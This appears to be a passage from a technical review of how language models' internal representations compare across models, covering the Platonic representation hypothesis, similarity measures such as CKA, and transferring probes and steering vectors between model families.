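If a change of coordinates alters a measure but not the model's function, the measure describes a particular set of weights rather than the function. Which coordinate changes preserve the function depends on where in the model the vectors are extracted. For example, an attention head scores earlier tokens by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix Λ and the keys by (Λ⁻¹)ᵀ keeps every score the same but can change the cosines between keys. Common ways of encoding token positions restrict Λ, but the cosines can still change. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses these cosines to decide which stored keys to delete. It could therefore delete the keys of different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function.

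According to the paper, training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model, but generalizing from that geometry requires evidence that it recurs across training runs.

It might seem best to use CCA, since the theorem on equal predictions allows any linear map. But if the hidden states have at least as many coordinates as there are texts, a linear map can match them to anything. Suppose the n rows of X are linearly independent, which is typical when d ≥ n. For any Y,

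A = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y gives XA = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y = Y.

A linear map from 4,096 coordinates can fit another model's hidden states perfectly on 1,024 texts, but it can fit random numbers just as well. Such a map therefore needs to be tested on held-out texts, as a linear probe does.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea that we perceive only shadows of an ideal reality. A photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same event, so image and text models should become more alike as they capture more about the events behind their data. Training on more tasks should also make models more alike, because fewer representations work for all of the tasks.

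Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on a range of other tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. They then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching images to vision models. Better language models had higher nearest-neighbour agreement with the vision models. Agreement was higher still for CLIP, whose training matches images with text, but fell after fine-tuning on image classification. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is limited because different senses can carry different information, as when touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

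Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger models can score higher without being more alike. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d coordinates each, CKA is about

d / (n + d).

With n = 1,024, that is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. The inflation is smaller in real hidden states, which vary in fewer directions, but it still grows with width. Depth can also inflate the score, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

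To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and recompute the best score over all layers. Repeating this gives a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time. They replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after the correction. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian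 representation hypothesis.

The correction may remove a real trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that calibrating the maximum over layers can make the CKA trend disappear, and leaves open whether overall geometry converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in more than scale. Neighbour agreement depends only on which items are closest, whereas CKA also depends on how similar the items are.

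Neighbour agreement has its own weakness, because it depends on the number of images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA 3B, using k = 10. Agreement was 0.135 with 1,024 captioned images, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average, and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest image may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes a car of the same make. Agreement between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew.

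Part of this drop comes from fixing the number of neighbours at ten, since the ten nearest neighbours are much closer together in a larger collection. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, agreement between text and images remained stable. But identical representations would agree at every distance, so the drop is good evidence that the shared structure is coarse. The drop also weakens the contrast Gröger and colleagues draw between local and global structure, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 images can cover a broad category.

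The evidence on newer models is mixed. Koepke and colleagues found that the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models levels off among recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, text and vision models agreed with each other far less than models of the same modality did.

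Width also complicates comparisons with human brains. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they support the hypothesis, because larger models tend to predict brain activity better. However, one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture. With this control, the benefit of scale shrank or reversed.

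Much of the dispute is about what convergence means. If it requires equal distances, models of different widths can hardly converge, but if it allows any linear map, agreement on a small sample is trivial. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) uses an intermediate standard, agreement up to a rotation. It proves that separately trained models meet this standard if their two kinds of data show the same world and the training pairs in both relate the same states of that world. Next-token prediction doesn't use such pairs, which may be why language models match vision models only partly. The paper's text encoder, with 109 million parameters, aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did, so the training objective seems to matter more than scale. But ordinary language models may have some of this structure too, since Murphy and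 Brostow report that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation when compared through the Jacobian lens.

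## Carrying a direction from one model to another

Two models that behave identically can have truth directions at right angles to each other, so a probe fitted on one may fail on the other. Whether it fails depends largely on how the models are related. Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, and the new model starts out with the old one's axes. Models trained separately have no common axes, so a researcher has to translate the direction into the second model's axes before using it there.

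### Successors of the same base model

Tsatsos tested the easier case with probes for harmful requests. He fitted a probe on each of four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5) and applied it unchanged to two models made from that base. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

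The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". In the successor models, the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other collections.

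For the distilled models, the old probe kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the successor's separation between the classes. If the rotation by an angle θ were the only cause of loss, it would have kept a share of cos θ, or 0.82 to 0.86. The size of the rotation also did not predict the change in accuracy. Distillation rotated 38 control directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts.

Transfer seems to require a shared base model. Tsatsos cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which directions for detecting hidden misbehaviour transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. It is also unclear how much of what the probes carry over is about harm itself. They beat a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest. On the other prompts, their lead was as small as 0.03, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests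 that sound harmful.

### Fitting a map on shared texts

To connect two unrelated models A and B, the researcher runs the same texts through both and looks for a matrix M and a vector b such that

h_B(x) ≈ M·h_A(x) + b

for every text x. This is an affine map, a linear map plus a constant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit it by ridge regression, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for their probes of places and dates. They connected instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using the hidden state at the last token of each text, a little under halfway through each model. The 12,800 training texts were 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia, each used once in full and once cut off at a word boundary. Every text therefore ends on the same word in all three models, even though their tokenizers differ.

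None of these sentences is labeled for truth or sentiment. A truth direction can transfer from A to B only if both models encode truth along directions that the map has already matched on ordinary text.

### One rule for steering and another for probes

Steering in model A moves a hidden state from h to h + δ. The corresponding movement in B is

[M(h + δ) + b] − [Mh + b] = Mδ,

so a displacement goes through the forward map, and the constant drops out.

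A probe w turns a hidden state of A into a score. To use it on a hidden state of B, we first have to translate that state back into A's coordinates with a reverse map, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c, which Sadeghi and Becker fit separately with the models exchanged. The score is then

w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w·c shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't change their ranking.

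The earlier example with a cat and a happy text shows what happens when someone confuses the two rules. Model A stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0, 1), while model B stores them as (1, 0) and (1, 1). The forward matrix M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the reverse matrix N has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).

| Direction in model A | After M | After Nᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for "cat", (1, 0) | (1, 0), wrong | (1, −1), correct |
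| Displacement towards "happy", (0, 1) | (1, 1), correct | (0, 1), wrong |

In B, the wrong probe assigns a score of 1 to a happy text without a cat, the same as to a cat text. The wrong displacement equals (1, 1) − (1, 0), so it adds happiness and removes a cat. If M is a rotation, N is its transpose, and both rules give the same vector. The vectors differ only when M stretches or skews the space.

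### Small models, large models and model stitching

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map of this kind exists whenever two models share a tokenizer and training data. They assume that such models use the same features with the same strengths. Each model's hidden state is then a linear projection of one universal vector r, so that

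h_S = P_S·r + b_S and h_T = P_T·r + b_T

for a source model S and a target model T. An approximate inverse of P_S recovers r from the source, and P_T projects it into the target.

The transfer is exact only if the source model keeps all the information that the target model uses. For example, if r has three coordinates and a small model keeps only two of them, no map from the small model to a large model that keeps all three can recover the third. The argument is therefore weakest for transfers from small to large models, which are also the most useful in practice.

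Bello and colleagues report that fixed affine maps preserve the effect of steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. For example, they carried a vector for dogs from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B. Adding it changed the larger model's continuation of a passage from talk of a new religion to talk of a dog-catcher and fleas. They also found that the feature dictionaries of the two models' sparse autoencoders are approximately linearly related. That test assumes that both dictionaries list their features in the same order, which separately trained autoencoders need not do.

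In 2025, Chen and colleagues instead used model stitching, which connects a layer of one network to a layer of another with a learned map. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Chen's group transferred sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between different sizes of the same model family. They used the two rules above and trained the forward and reverse maps together so that each would undo the other. But they tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results can't show which transfers better. Oozeer and colleagues had also transferred steering vectors with learned maps in 2025.

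In March 2026, Gorbett and Jana translated between models at the end of the network. Sadeghi and Becker describe this method as an affine map on final hidden states that lets one model's output table decode another model's state. The theorem on equal predictions makes a linear map most plausible at this point, so success there is only weak evidence that one would work in the middle layers.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

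Sadeghi and Becker first asked whether a single direction can serve both purposes within one model. Marks and Tegmark had compared a fitted probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ.

Here Δ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within the two classes. When λ is small, the direction tilts away from directions with high within-class variance, and it approaches the Fisher discriminant as λ goes to 0 if Σ has an inverse. When λ is very large, the direction approaches that of Δ. For example, if Δ is (3, 1) and the within-class variances along the two axes are 9 and 1, the direction lies 72° from the first axis for λ = 0, 38° for λ = 5 and 18° for very large λ. The value 5 is the average variance per coordinate, which Sadeghi and Becker call τ and use as the unit for λ.

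They scored probes by AUROC on true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on positive and negative restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the best wrong one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of words like "great" over words like "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

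A direction could score better in such a comparison merely by disturbing the model more. The comparison therefore held the side effect equal across directions, measuring it as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. The permitted divergence was tiny, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.

| Concept and model | Best probes, λ/τ | Best steering, λ/τ | Steering at λ = τ relative to the mean difference |
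|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1 to 3 | 316 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100 to 316 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3 to 1 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10 to 32 | 1.00 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. Gemma is the most extreme example. Its mean difference is almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but adding it still changes the model's answers.

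A simple calculation predicts most of this pattern. If only the component along Δ influences the answer, the steering effect is proportional to the cosine between w(λ) and Δ, multiplied by the maximum steering strength within the side-effect limit. At the discriminant end, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the maximum strength is only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. Across the 14 directions tested, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00.

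The separation between probing and steering also appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (ten layers in each of three models, for two concepts). The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where adding the mean difference didn't make the answers more truthful. In 55 combinations, the ranges of best directions did not overlap. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so the 60 combinations amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

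The exact best direction for steering is much less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% larger effect than the mean difference. But the probes used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The best direction for probing still differed from the best one for steering.

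### What survives between model families

Sadeghi and Becker then carried probes and mean differences between all three models. For probes, the table shows the share of the target model's above-chance AUROC that the imported probe keeps. For steering, it shows the effect of the imported mean difference relative to that of the target's own.

| Transfer | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
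|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Truthfulness, Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
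| Sentiment, Llama to Gemma | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment, Qwen to Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sentiment, Qwen to Gemma | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to Qwen | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The choice of rule matters most when Gemma is involved. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule perform at about chance, and mean differences carried out of Gemma with the probe rule no longer steer the receiving model. Gemma's hidden states probably vary strongly along directions unrelated to either concept, and a probe fails when the forward map reproduces that variation.

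With the correct rules, probes keep 81% to 91% and steering vectors keep 44% to 93%, with a steering average of about two thirds. The probe's share is higher in 11 of the 12 transfers. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call a share of at least 80% strong and a share below 50% weak. By that standard, only the probe carries over for truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, while both the probe and the steering vector carry over for sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. The other nine transfers are inconclusive because the steering share falls between the two thresholds.

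AUROC also makes the imported probes look better than they are, because it can't exceed 1 and a large loss of separation near that limit lowers it only slightly. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the imported one keeps 85% of the part above chance, it scores about 0.90. For two normal distributions with equal spread, that means losing almost a third of the distance between the classes. The imported probes keep 65% to 79% of this distance, and by this measure they outperform steering in only 9 of the 12 transfers.

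Part of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's hidden states on new Wikipedia sentences, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. Because the transfers involve only three models, a peculiarity of Gemma could also affect eight rows of the table.

The contrast is clearer for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker took six answers from each model to each of 4,000 factual questions, and labelled a question "unknown" to a model if none of its answers was correct. Adding the mean difference for "unknown" made the models decline to answer more often, mainly on questions where their wrong answers varied from sample to sample. Imported probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC, or 82% to 92% of the distance between the classes. Imported mean differences produced only 30% to 79% of the increase in refusals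 on the questions with varying wrong answers. However, the labels come from each model's own answers, so "unknown" covers partly different questions in each model.

A direction imported from another model can work even if it doesn't resemble the receiving model's own direction. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference but still had about 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment, so a low cosine with it is weak evidence that an imported vector won't work.

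### A rotation fitted on words

Murphy and Brostow transferred a different kind of vector, the Jacobian lens direction, along which a model's tendency to output a particular word rises fastest. They compared 23 language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Within each model, they computed the cosine similarities between the directions for 1,456 English words. They then compared these similarities across families with a version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated vectors.

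Alignment between the models rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the depth. Alignment between their output tables alone was 0.64, higher than in the early layers but lower than in the late ones. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the layers with random ones but kept the trained tables, late alignment fell to 0.57, so the trained layers account for a good part of the agreement. Removing what simple word co-occurrence and GloVe vectors could explain lowered late alignment only from 0.78 to 0.72.

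They then fitted two kinds of map between models on the directions of 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. One was a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect. The other was an unrestricted linear map fitted by ridge regression. They made 56 transfers between models of similar size from different families.

Murphy and Brostow's headline result is that the rotation recovers 92% of the steering achieved by the linear map. This figure measures how well the side effects of steering match, not how strong the steering is. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". For each test word, they measured how the imported direction changed the scores of about 2,500 other words, and correlated the ranking of these changes with the ranking produced by the receiving model's own direction. In the middle of the network, the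 rank correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the linear map. In late layers, it was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the linear map. In both cases, the rotation's correlation is about 92% of the linear map's.

Rotating a direction into the receiving model did not weaken its effect. In late layers, the rotated direction raised the log-probability of the intended word by 17.6 nats, the same as with the linear map and slightly more than with the receiving model's own direction. In middle layers, it made the intended word the top prediction in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the linear map.

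Maps between the ordinary hidden states of language models did at least as well as maps that used the Jacobian lens, so the lens was not necessary for this result. With ordinary hidden states, the rank correlation was 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for a linear map. The gap between the two comes mostly from unequal scaling along each model's own axes. When Murphy and Brostow evened out that scaling separately in each model, the rotation scored 0.84 in the middle layers and 0.77 in the late ones.

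They also argue that angles in the residual stream may be less arbitrary than the theory of word pairs suggests, because the normalization before each block rules out most changes of coordinates. For example, suppose normalization divides each vector by its length, and the first coordinate of every hidden state is doubled. After normalization, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same as before, but (1, 1) becomes (0.89, 0.45) instead of (0.71, 0.71). Any linear map that corrected this would change at least one of the other two vectors. Only rotations and uniform scaling avoid this problem.

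This explains why one model's angles are meaningful, but not why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic representation hypothesis explains the similarity, but leave testing this to future work.

### From words to images and character traits

Some of the same rotations also work outside language models. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, rotated it into the image encoder of the vision–language model Qwen3-VL 2B, and added it to a photograph of a dog. Qwen then identified the animal as an elephant. Over 24 pairs of objects and four source models, this worked in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for Qwen's own vectors. When they added a vector to only one half of an image containing two dogs, Qwen usually identified the new object only in that half.

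Qwen3-VL learned from paired images and text, so its agreement with language models may come from the pairing. Image classifiers trained only on numbered categories avoid this problem. Vectors rotated between 19 such classifiers and the 23 language models had a positive effect in both directions for all 437 pairs, but the effect was only about 20% to 23% as large as that of the receiving model's own vectors. In the classifiers, two thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories.

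Character traits are closer to the concepts that most researchers want to steer. Murphy and Brostow computed mean differences for seven traits in four instruction-tuned models and moved them between models with rotations fitted only on the hidden states of single words. On average, the imported vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 78%. That is close to what Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness, even though their maps were fitted on whole sentences and were not restricted to rotations.

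### Tokenizers, single words and training data

Directions transfer best between models that have the most in common. The successors in Tsatsos's study share a tokenizer, an architecture and their starting weights with the base model. Bello and colleagues' hypothesis requires a common tokenizer and common training data, and they test steering only within one model family. An auditor can't tell from these results whether a probe will still work when a developer replaces a model with one trained from scratch.

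Sadeghi and Becker handle the difference in tokenizers by ending every text at a word boundary. Their maps therefore match the models at the ends of words. No one has tested whether the maps also work in the middle of a word, where one model may have read two fragments and another the entire word. Steering during a long answer affects many such positions, but Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effects of steering only on the next token of neutral sentences.

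The Jacobian lens study used only words that are single tokens in all five tokenizers. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 met this and the other selection criteria. Common words occur often in every model's training text, so their vectors should be among the best learned and the most alike across models. It is untested whether names and technical terms that span several tokens would transfer as well.

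Training data is the hardest factor to separate. Language models from different companies probably learn from much of the same public text, so their geometry could be similar because they share documents, rather than because the text describes the same world. Removing co-occurrence statistics excludes only the simplest version of this explanation. The image classifiers are a better control because they were trained without any text, and most of the steering effect disappeared with them. A direct test would be to train two language models of the same design on collections with no documents in common, then check whether directions transfer between them as well as they do between two models trained on the same collection.
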